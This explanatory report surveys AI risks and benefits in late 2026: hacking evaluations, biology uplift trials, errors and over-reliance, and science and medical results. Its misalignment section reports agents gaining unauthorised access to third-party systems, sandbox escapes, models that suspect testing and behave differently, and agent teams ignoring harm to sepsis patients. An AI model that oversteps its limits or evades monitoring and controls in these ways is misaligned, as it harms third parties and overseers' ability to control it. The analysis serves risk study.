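The test covers only one network, and it doesn't show what a criminal could do with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, because AISI switched off the safeguards against hacking. But safeguards on a company's servers have no effect on an open-weight model that someone has downloaded, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models.

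The NCSC says that today's AI attack software is noisy, which makes it easy to detect, although future versions may be stealthier. This weakness makes AI less dangerous to a bank whose staff watch the network around the clock, but it does little to protect a small charity where nobody looks at the logs.

Unreliability also limits defenders more than attackers. If an attacker's agent fails, it can try another target, but a defender's agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers may do as much damage as an intruder. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the NCSC's Dave Chismon therefore expects AI to favour attackers in the short term. The FBI nevertheless advises organisations to automate basic steps such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating infected machines, with people reviewing the decisions afterwards. This seems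 sensible where mistakes are easy to reverse.

Gaps in AI's abilities do more to hide the danger of cyberattacks than to reduce it. A criminal can choose the targets and make the other decisions that AI handles badly, and leave the repetitive searching to agents. Someone who watches an agent fail at office work may assume that it would also be poor at hacking, and so underestimate the danger.

### What AI contributed to the Binance theft

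In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Futurism reported that Binance's investigators found the thieves had prepared for months, including through sham job interviews and by taking over an AI tool.

The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (Jerusalem Post, 2026), thinks the tool was the only new element and that no other step needed AI. In his view, it was new for the victim, rather than the attacker, to have the AI.

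How much of the $6.3 billion loss can be attributed to AI depends on what would have happened without the tool. AI was necessary for the whole loss if the thieves had no other way in, but it may have added almost nothing if they would have found another. Suppose they had a 40 per cent chance of success without the tool and a 50 per cent chance with it. The tool then added 10 percentage points, or $630 million in expected losses. Nobody can observe the thieves' chance of success without the tool, and investigators can only reconstruct what they actually did.

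The case also shows why a count of AI-assisted attacks is a poor measure of damage. A count limited to attackers' use of AI might exclude the Binance theft, while a broader one would give it the same weight as the theft of a small shop's customer list. If the Binance theft belongs in the total, it could account for most of a year's losses.

Binance's experience suggests another risk from uneven ability. A company may give an AI tool access to important systems because the tool does its job well, even though it is bad at detecting deception. The FBI recommends that any internal tool that reads outside material, such as emails or invoices, be unable to make payments or change records without a person's approval.

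### How researchers test for biological risk

Biology has no equivalent of Japan's breach reports, and collecting similar data would mean waiting for attacks to happen. Researchers can instead run an uplift study, using harmless laboratory tasks that require some of the same basic skills as dangerous work. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, and assessors who don't know who was in which group decide who succeeded.

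*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on such a trial, run with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because only four people with AI and five without it succeeded. If ten had succeeded with AI and five without it, the difference would still not have been statistically significant. The trial can therefore rule out a very large effect, such as AI turning most novices into competent laboratory workers, but not a doubling of a small success rate.

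Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better at four of the five tasks. For example, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

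In the earlier example of Ruth and Omar, the expected toll from a deliberate release was 1.6 deaths a year without AI. If the danger rose and fell with success at a typical task, the trial's results would be compatible with anything from 1.2 to 4.2 deaths a year with AI. This assumption is crude, since an attacker would have to succeed at many tasks and also need materials and a motive. But it shows that a result with no significant difference can be compatible with a large increase in risk.

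### What the trial says about later models

Written tests from the same period were much more alarming. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. If this skill had carried over to the laboratory, novices with AI should have done very well. The novices may have struggled to describe what had gone wrong, or lacked the practice to follow correct advice. A high score on a written test is therefore weak evidence that a model can guide a beginner through practical work.

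The trial is only weak evidence about the models of December 2026, which are several generations newer. They may be better at noticing a beginner's mistake or asking for missing information. In METR's pilot study on a programming task, the newer model helped people much more than the older one. That doesn't show there would be the same gain in a laboratory, where better advice doesn't make cells grow faster, but the older trial can't rule out a gain either.

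The trial also leaves out people with scientific training. A novice may not notice when a model gives bad advice, while a trained biologist can discard it and use the rest. AI might therefore help trained people more than novices, although they also need less help. Measuring this would take a separate trial with experts.

### Developers' thresholds

Because such trials take months, developers have to judge each new model with less evidence. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

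When a model reaches a threshold, the company applies stronger safeguards, even if no one has shown the model helping a person make a weapon. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to an agent as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic's current safeguards depend partly on who is using the model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has strong restrictions on biology and hacking, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. This lets scientists do work that a blanket refusal would block, but it also means that security depends partly on Anthropic's checks on applicants.

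In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos is below the higher threshold but doubts that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden change in advance. AISI's hacking results make this doubt reasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and the next generation succeeded in every completed run. Sol's success rate alone would have given no sign that the change was so close.

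A similar jump could happen in biology if a new model improved the one weak step that had been holding back a whole project. Tests that score each step separately might reveal the weak step, but a test of the whole project would show little progress until that step improved.

In biology, unlike in hacking, the gaps in today's AI abilities probably reduce the danger. A failed laboratory procedure takes weeks and uses up materials, so an attacker can't repeat it thousands of times, and the novices' poor results suggest that practical skill is still a serious obstacle. But this protection will last only as long as those gaps do, and most of the evidence for it is from 2025. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models, and including a comparison group that uses the previous generation, would show whether the obstacle is shrinking.

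## Safety: errors, over-reliance and misaligned behaviour

AI can harm hospital patients even if nobody attacks the hospital. A model may state the wrong dose, a nurse may trust it with a question it handles badly, or an agent may do something nobody asked for. The evidence is strongest for errors, because anyone can compare an answer with the facts. Good experiments and some well-documented cases show over-reliance, but there is no reliable count of the harm it causes. Agents have also acted against their developers' intentions in real incidents, though the claim that this could end in catastrophe still rests mostly on argument.

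### Why models are confidently wrong

AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which draws on interviews with experts, lists reliability as one of eight obstacles to automating most mental work. Models sometimes invent facts and often state them confidently. AISI suggests that training may encourage this.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is 20 per cent sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Training on such scores therefore teaches it to guess. If the test instead deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and the model would do better to say "I don't know" unless it was more than 50 per cent sure. Developers can therefore reduce confident errors by changing the scoring, though a model that keeps declining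 to answer is not much use.

Poor judgment in a model's output is harder to spot than invented facts, which are easy to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 still shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in research. The model cites papers that have little to do with the question and overestimates the novelty of small variations on existing work. Each sentence it writes may be true, so a reader has to know the field to see what is wrong.

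A model's error rate depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra's error rate ranges from about 2 per cent on very hard mathematics problems to about 27 per cent on operating a computer.

An agent that fails partway may also leave things worse than it found them. For example, a clinic might have an agent move 10,000 patient records to a new system, deleting each old record as it goes. If the agent stops after 6,000, neither system has all the records, and the clinic may not find out until a patient turns up. A success rate doesn't distinguish this failure from that of an agent that stops at the first difficulty and asks for help, but the difference matters more to the clinic than a few points of accuracy.

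### Small rates at very large scale

With around a billion users, even rare errors add up. Here is a rough calculation for health questions, in which every rate is hypothetical:

1. A billion people each ask one health question a month.
2. One answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, which makes 1 million bad answers.
3. One user in ten fails to notice and acts on the answer, which leaves 100,000.
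4. One in 100 of those comes to harm, or 1,000 people a month.

If each of the three rates could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 37 to 27,000. People who agree that AI makes mistakes can therefore still disagree widely about how much harm it does. The total also doesn't show whether AI makes things worse. If 1,500 of these people would have been harmed each month if they had used a search engine or asked nobody, the chatbot has prevented 500 injuries a month.

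Errors by a widely used model also tend to repeat. A doctor with a false belief about a drug misinforms their own patients, while a model may misinform everyone who asks about the drug. But the developer may be able to correct the mistake for everyone at once.

### Trusting a system too far

Morris and colleagues suggest that impressive results in one area lead users to overestimate a system's weakest abilities. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case from 2023, lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it had answered yes. They went on defending the brief after the other side couldn't find the decisions. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the fake opinions.

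Models have improved a lot since then, so the case is better evidence about people than about Fable or Astra. The lawyers could have looked up the decisions in a legal database, but they took fluent legal writing as a sign that the research was sound.

Better models can make this problem worse. If a system gets 10 per cent of answers wrong and a user checks them all, catching nine errors in ten, 1 per cent of the answers are wrong and unnoticed. Suppose its successor gets only 2 per cent wrong, so the user relaxes and checks a quarter of the answers, still catching nine in ten of the errors among those. About 1.6 per cent of the answers are then wrong and unnoticed, even though the system makes a fifth as many mistakes.

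Checking is even harder when people use AI for work they couldn't do without it. In the tests of Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of 32 participants in two research exercises said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. They would also have struggled to check all of its work in that time. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, though the low scores may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as misplaced trust.

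Morris and colleagues want developers to show users a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses, and to build models that warn people about tasks the models do badly or recommend another model. They admit that the profiles could confuse people. A more basic problem with the warnings is that a model won't give one when it is confident in a wrong answer.

### Vulnerable users

Some people turn to a chatbot when they are least able to judge its replies. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, but if it replied badly to 1 per cent of these users, about 12,000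 people would have received a bad reply in a week.

Newer models don't always do better. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave some worse replies than earlier models to people discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own app. A company that builds its own chatbot on the same model writes its own instructions, so its users may not get the fix. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's mental-health results as comparable to Opus 5's.

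These tests can reveal bad replies, but they can't show how many people are harmed. The same chatbot may comfort one lonely person and encourage another's delusion. To measure the overall effect, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without access to the chatbot. They would also have to look at the most vulnerable people separately, because an average could hide severe harm to a few.

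### Agents that exceed their instructions

A system is misaligned when it pursues something its developers or users did not intend. The Hugging Face break-in is one example. Another came to light in August, when AISI reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

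Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems during security tests. Anthropic searched its records for more such cases.

| Where | Number examined | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 43 runs | 9 runs | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | about 141,000 transcripts | 3 incidents | 1 in 47,000 |
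| Anthropic's wider search | about 481 million transcripts | 4 incidents | 1 in 120 million |

None of these rates applies to ordinary use. In most of the 481 million transcripts, Claude probably had no way to reach an outside system, so the last rate understates how often the behaviour occurs when it is possible. The models in the security tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. With only 43 runs, AISI's results are compatible with a true rate from 11 to 35 per cent.

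The searches were also imperfect. The first missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. In the second, Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan picked out, and a reviewer with the first model's blind spots could overlook the same things.

These cases may not all count as misalignment. In the four earlier incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. If Claude believed them, it thought it was attacking practice targets, and the fault lay largely with the people who set up the test. This explanation doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents, which acknowledged in their reasoning that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their assignment.

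### Why Anthropic rates the risk as low

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in security tests had made it less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it.

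Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. One reason, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2* in the software directory TrustList, is that the model matched or beat Anthropic's recent models on most measures of alignment. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that, in controlled tests, the model also escaped less often from sandboxes, which are closed-off environments meant to contain a program.

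Even rare escapes would matter for an agent that works constantly. Suppose one job in 10,000 offers an opportunity to break out, and the agent takes 3 per cent of these opportunities. In a million jobs, it would have 100 opportunities and break out about three times.

The broader argument comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its main claims are roughly these:

1. Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
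2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
3. It is very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned across the board without Anthropic having noticed.
4. A model might misbehave only in particular situations that the tests missed, but the expected harm is low.
5. Monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situational misalignment. They are only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model is misaligned across the board.

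The size of the risk depends heavily on what numbers the words stand for. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and the controls would stop 60 per cent of attempts, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is at most 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. If the figures are 5 per cent and 50 per cent, the maximum is 2.5 per cent. Ruth might consider either chance low, but Omar certainly would not.

Models often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens evidence from tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has done little to estimate how this suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes and that, as models grow, their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly.

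Outsiders have checked the argument only in part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2. In *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong complains that Anthropic argues poorly for two further claims: that it has considered enough routes to disaster, and that nobody is likely to misalign a model on purpose.

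The rating also covers only catastrophic harm. It is compatible with plenty of wrong answers, deleted files and bad advice.

A better-behaved model can be riskier. In April, Anthropic called its first Mythos model its best-aligned so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the company compared the model to expert mountain guides, who lead their clients to more dangerous places. Suppose an older agent misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and does £100 of damage each time, an expected loss of 10p per task. Its successor misbehaves a tenth as often but does £10,000 of damage each time, because people trust it with the company's bank account. The expected loss rises to £1 per task.

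### Teams of agents

Developers mostly test one agent at a time, while companies increasingly use several together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

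The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the sepsis goal meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to $1,445. A program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half of the cases. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

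Programs from teams of agents missed more sepsis patients than programs from single agents. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases, which means about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models don't always make worse teams. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

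Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the effect seen when bystanders each assume that someone else will call an ambulance. Programmers in a team often didn't test the complete program. When they did notice that it would miss sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, excuse it or leave it to someone else.

To see how much this explains, the researchers compared runs that matched on whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The table shows how far the share of sepsis cases caught was above the ordinary team's share, in percentage points averaged across models.

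| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain left after allowing for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (not significant) | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 32 | 12 |

These three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. This is a statistical association based on a Claude model's classification of the behaviour, but the experiments with a safety lead support it. Making one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, restored most of the missing testing and repair. The written specification worked differently, apparently by making every programmer more cautious. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every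 programmer to take personal responsibility for safety.

On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller or absent for most others. All the models came from Anthropic. The goals conflicted by design, so ordinary teams with compatible goals may do better. The results still matter for products like Fable 5.2, which can direct more than a thousand subagents.

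The programmers failed partly because they stuck to their assignments, which is what OpenAI's agents should have done at Hugging Face. An agent that will go beyond its instructions may save patients, but it may also break into a company. A safety lead avoids some of this trade-off, because only one agent gets the wider authority and people can watch it more closely.

### Whether jaggedness makes AI safer

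Morris and colleagues describe two opposite ways in which uneven ability could affect safety. The first is the "Golem Problem", named after the clay giant of Jewish legend, which is strong and obedient but has no sense. A system may be superhuman at programming yet fail to foresee what its program will do. Mythos 5.2 has some of this unevenness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check in 30 hours, but misjudges which research ideas are new.

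The opposite claim is that a very uneven system can't carry out a complex harmful plan alone, because it needs people to do what it can't. Anthropic relied on a similar argument in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which lists "limited reliability on complex tasks" among the reasons that model could not undermine the company's assessment of it.

Both claims can be right, since they concern different harms. Two systems might both average about 80 per cent across five abilities, one by scoring 80 per cent on each and the other by scoring 99 per cent on four and 5 per cent on the fifth. If a plan needs all five abilities, and failures are independent, the even system completes it 33 per cent of the time and the uneven one 5 per cent. In everyday work that uses one ability at a time, both fail about equally often. But people who have seen the uneven system succeed 99 times in 100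 may have stopped checking its work by the time a task needs the fifth ability, so its failures are more likely to cause accidents.

The protection also disappears if the uneven system can get help with its weakness. With help from another AI that is 80 per cent reliable at the fifth ability, its chance of completing the plan rises to 77 per cent, more than twice that of the even system. The helper could also be a person who doesn't know what the plan is for.

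The risk also depends on which abilities a system lacks. Poor long-term planning makes a harmful plan harder to carry out, but poor judgement about consequences doesn't, and it may remove what would have made the system stop.

For now, gaps in AI systems' abilities probably limit what a misaligned system could achieve alone. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Each new model will need its own assessment. Morris and colleagues call for research into how jaggedness relates to real-world risk. One useful experiment would be to give the same harmless projects to models with similar average scores but different jaggedness, then count how many projects each model finishes alone and how many of its mistakes its human supervisors miss.

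## What today's systems deliver in science, medicine and productivity

People tolerate AI's mistakes because they expect benefits. Judging those benefits as strictly as the risks means distinguishing between the benefits AI already provides, the benefits people hope for, and the amount they are spending on it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that, apart from a well-understood set, all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs that make it equal zero) lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

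In October an internal OpenAI model had proved a weaker result, that the zeros lie within a certain distance of the line. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10 quadrillion. If we ignore smaller factors, the October result guarantees that the standard prediction of this number is right to within about 100 trillion, while the Riemann hypothesis guarantees about 100 million.

Alpöge published no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

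1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

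The two verified checkers were new. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of them, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent told to prove a hard theorem might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

A proof can be valid even if nobody understands it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written-out versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

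### How many problems AI has solved

A count of many results is better evidence of progress than one famous theorem, which could be a fluke. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any single year of that period was four, so the recent annual pace is about 16 times the earlier record.

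The ranking measures attention, which is only a rough guide to importance. Mathematicians may mention a problem often because hundreds of other results depend on it, or because it is easy to explain. The count also gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as the hundredth problem on the list. *Q* (2026), an August note on how much discovery has accelerated, considered mathematicians' earlier lists, such as Hilbert's problems and the Millennium problems. It concluded that mathematics had probably sped up but that the value of AI's contributions was hard to measure. The autumn results leave little doubt that mathematics has sped up, but the value of AI's contributions is as hard to measure as before.

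### Why thousands of failures don't matter

On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model got a publishable result on roughly 9 per cent. It fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. The failures hardly matter, because a failed proof harms nobody and uses only computing time.

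That cost is fairly low. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. Counting only the successes would make each result look about eleven times cheaper. OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August at under $2,000 each, but *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without success.

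The low price doesn't apply to every result. OpenAI says its result on the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure, and the proof of the full hypothesis took Alpöge months of work with Claude.

Checking a result takes little effort only if a computer can do it, as it can for the 42 per cent of the 372 October results that came with a complete Lean proof. People have to read the other 216 or so, which would take one specialist about four years at a rate of one a week. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Counterexamples are often easier to verify, since one case is enough to refute a general claim, but they make up only 78 of the results.

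Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One result is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For a billion data points, the new method would save less than one step in a trillion, even if it had no overhead. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them, as mathematical ideas often have. That is a good reason to value the proofs, but nobody can yet say which industries or patients will benefit.

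### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In medicine, the AI is much less impressive, but the benefit to patients is better established. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, with the software marking suspicious areas for them.

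The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. These cancers matter because screening missed them or they grew quickly afterward. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The cancer counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

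| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent is statistically significant, but the 12 per cent drop in interval cancers is not. If AI had no effect on interval cancers, chance alone would produce a gap of 11 or more cases about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was acceptably close to the usual method, and found that it was.

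Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help women. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only 11 fewer turned up between screenings, as what are called interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, so AI gave those women an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would do more damage than leaving them alone. The trial doesn't yet show which cancers belong to which group. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Showing whether AI reduces deaths would take much longer.

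The labour saving is clearer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* cites a 44 per cent reduction in radiologists' reading work. A country with too few radiologists could benefit from this saving even if the extra cancers detected turned out to matter little.

The trial tested Transpara, a specialised program for reading mammograms, so none of this is evidence about Fable or Astra. It enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. A hospital can test a program like Transpara thoroughly because the program does only one job. A chatbot may answer a question about a child's fever correctly and get the next question wrong, and a trial of one kind of question would reveal little about how it handles other kinds.

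Even a specialised program can behave differently in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On nearly 116,000 old scans, the system caught 54.1 per cent of cancers, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. These shares are lower than Sweden's partly because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. When 12 sites ran the system on new scans, its scores had shifted, and the researchers concluded that the threshold for flagging a scan would have to change. Without that change, a hospital could have recalled too many women or too few.

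### From a protein to a drug

Language models are also starting to do work that used to need specialised biology programs. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. According to UA.News, about 11 per cent of the designs bound.

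As in mathematics, a low success rate is fine if testing is cheap enough. A laboratory can make many designs and discard the ones that don't stick to their target. But a protein that sticks isn't yet a medicine. It also has to:

- bind tightly to its target and not to healthy tissue
- change the course of the disease
- survive in the body long enough to work, without provoking a dangerous immune reaction
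- be practical to manufacture and store
- prove safe and effective in people

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 protein designs and 110 of them bind. If half of the remaining candidates passed each of five later tests, three or four would become drugs. Even if AI produced ten times as many binding proteins, the later tests would still take years and need funding. The benefit to patients therefore depends heavily on whether AI also gets better at predicting which candidates will fail those tests.

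Ideas for experiments are even further from a result. Mathur and colleagues found that a team of five language models came up with more scientific ideas than any of its members alone, because the models had uneven abilities and were strong in different fields. But another AI model judged whether the ideas were new and coherent, and nobody tested them.

### Large gains at work, small ones in the statistics

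Workplace studies have found sizeable productivity gains in particular jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers while their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, they resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Beginners improved most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

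Saving time doesn't always lead to more output. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive an AI assistant. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers could not detect any change in the amount or type of other work they did. Both studies tested assistants much weaker than today's agents. METR's developer trials tentatively suggest that the gains have grown since.

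National figures show much less. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the US economy. In May, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two strong evidence. Growth in total factor productivity, the measure Acemoglu used, remained in line with its recent levels.

These indicators set a high bar because the lab defines transformation as explosive growth driven by AI, and an economy could benefit a great deal from AI without growing that fast. Some of the positive signs are also weak evidence. One of the two strong signs, the rising share of income that goes to owners of capital, was already rising long before today's AI. One of the mild signs, the growing share of computers and similar equipment in business assets, measures what firms have bought rather than how much they benefited from it.

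Arithmetic explains much of the difference between the experiments and the statistics. If half of all workers use AI for a fifth of their work and do that part in 20 per cent less time, total working time falls by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. Spread over five years, that adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations. If half of the saved time produces nothing that is sold, the gain falls to 0.2 points. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points is lower still because he expects AI to take over less of the work.

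Firms also have to spend time and money before they benefit from AI. If a company with 100 staff takes five of them off their usual work for a year to reorganise its records for AI agents, its output may fall. The reorganised records are valuable, but national statistics mostly don't count this kind of work as investment. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises, even if the project goes well from the start.

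Some of AI's benefits don't show up in economic statistics. Gross domestic product mainly counts what people pay for, so someone who gets good free advice from a chatbot and cancels a £100 appointment with an adviser is better off, but measured output falls. An earlier cancer diagnosis or a new theorem also barely registers. But unmeasured benefits can't explain every disappointing figure. If AI were already doing a large part of the economy's paid work, firms would be producing much more with the same staff, or the same amount with far fewer, and that would show up in the statistics.

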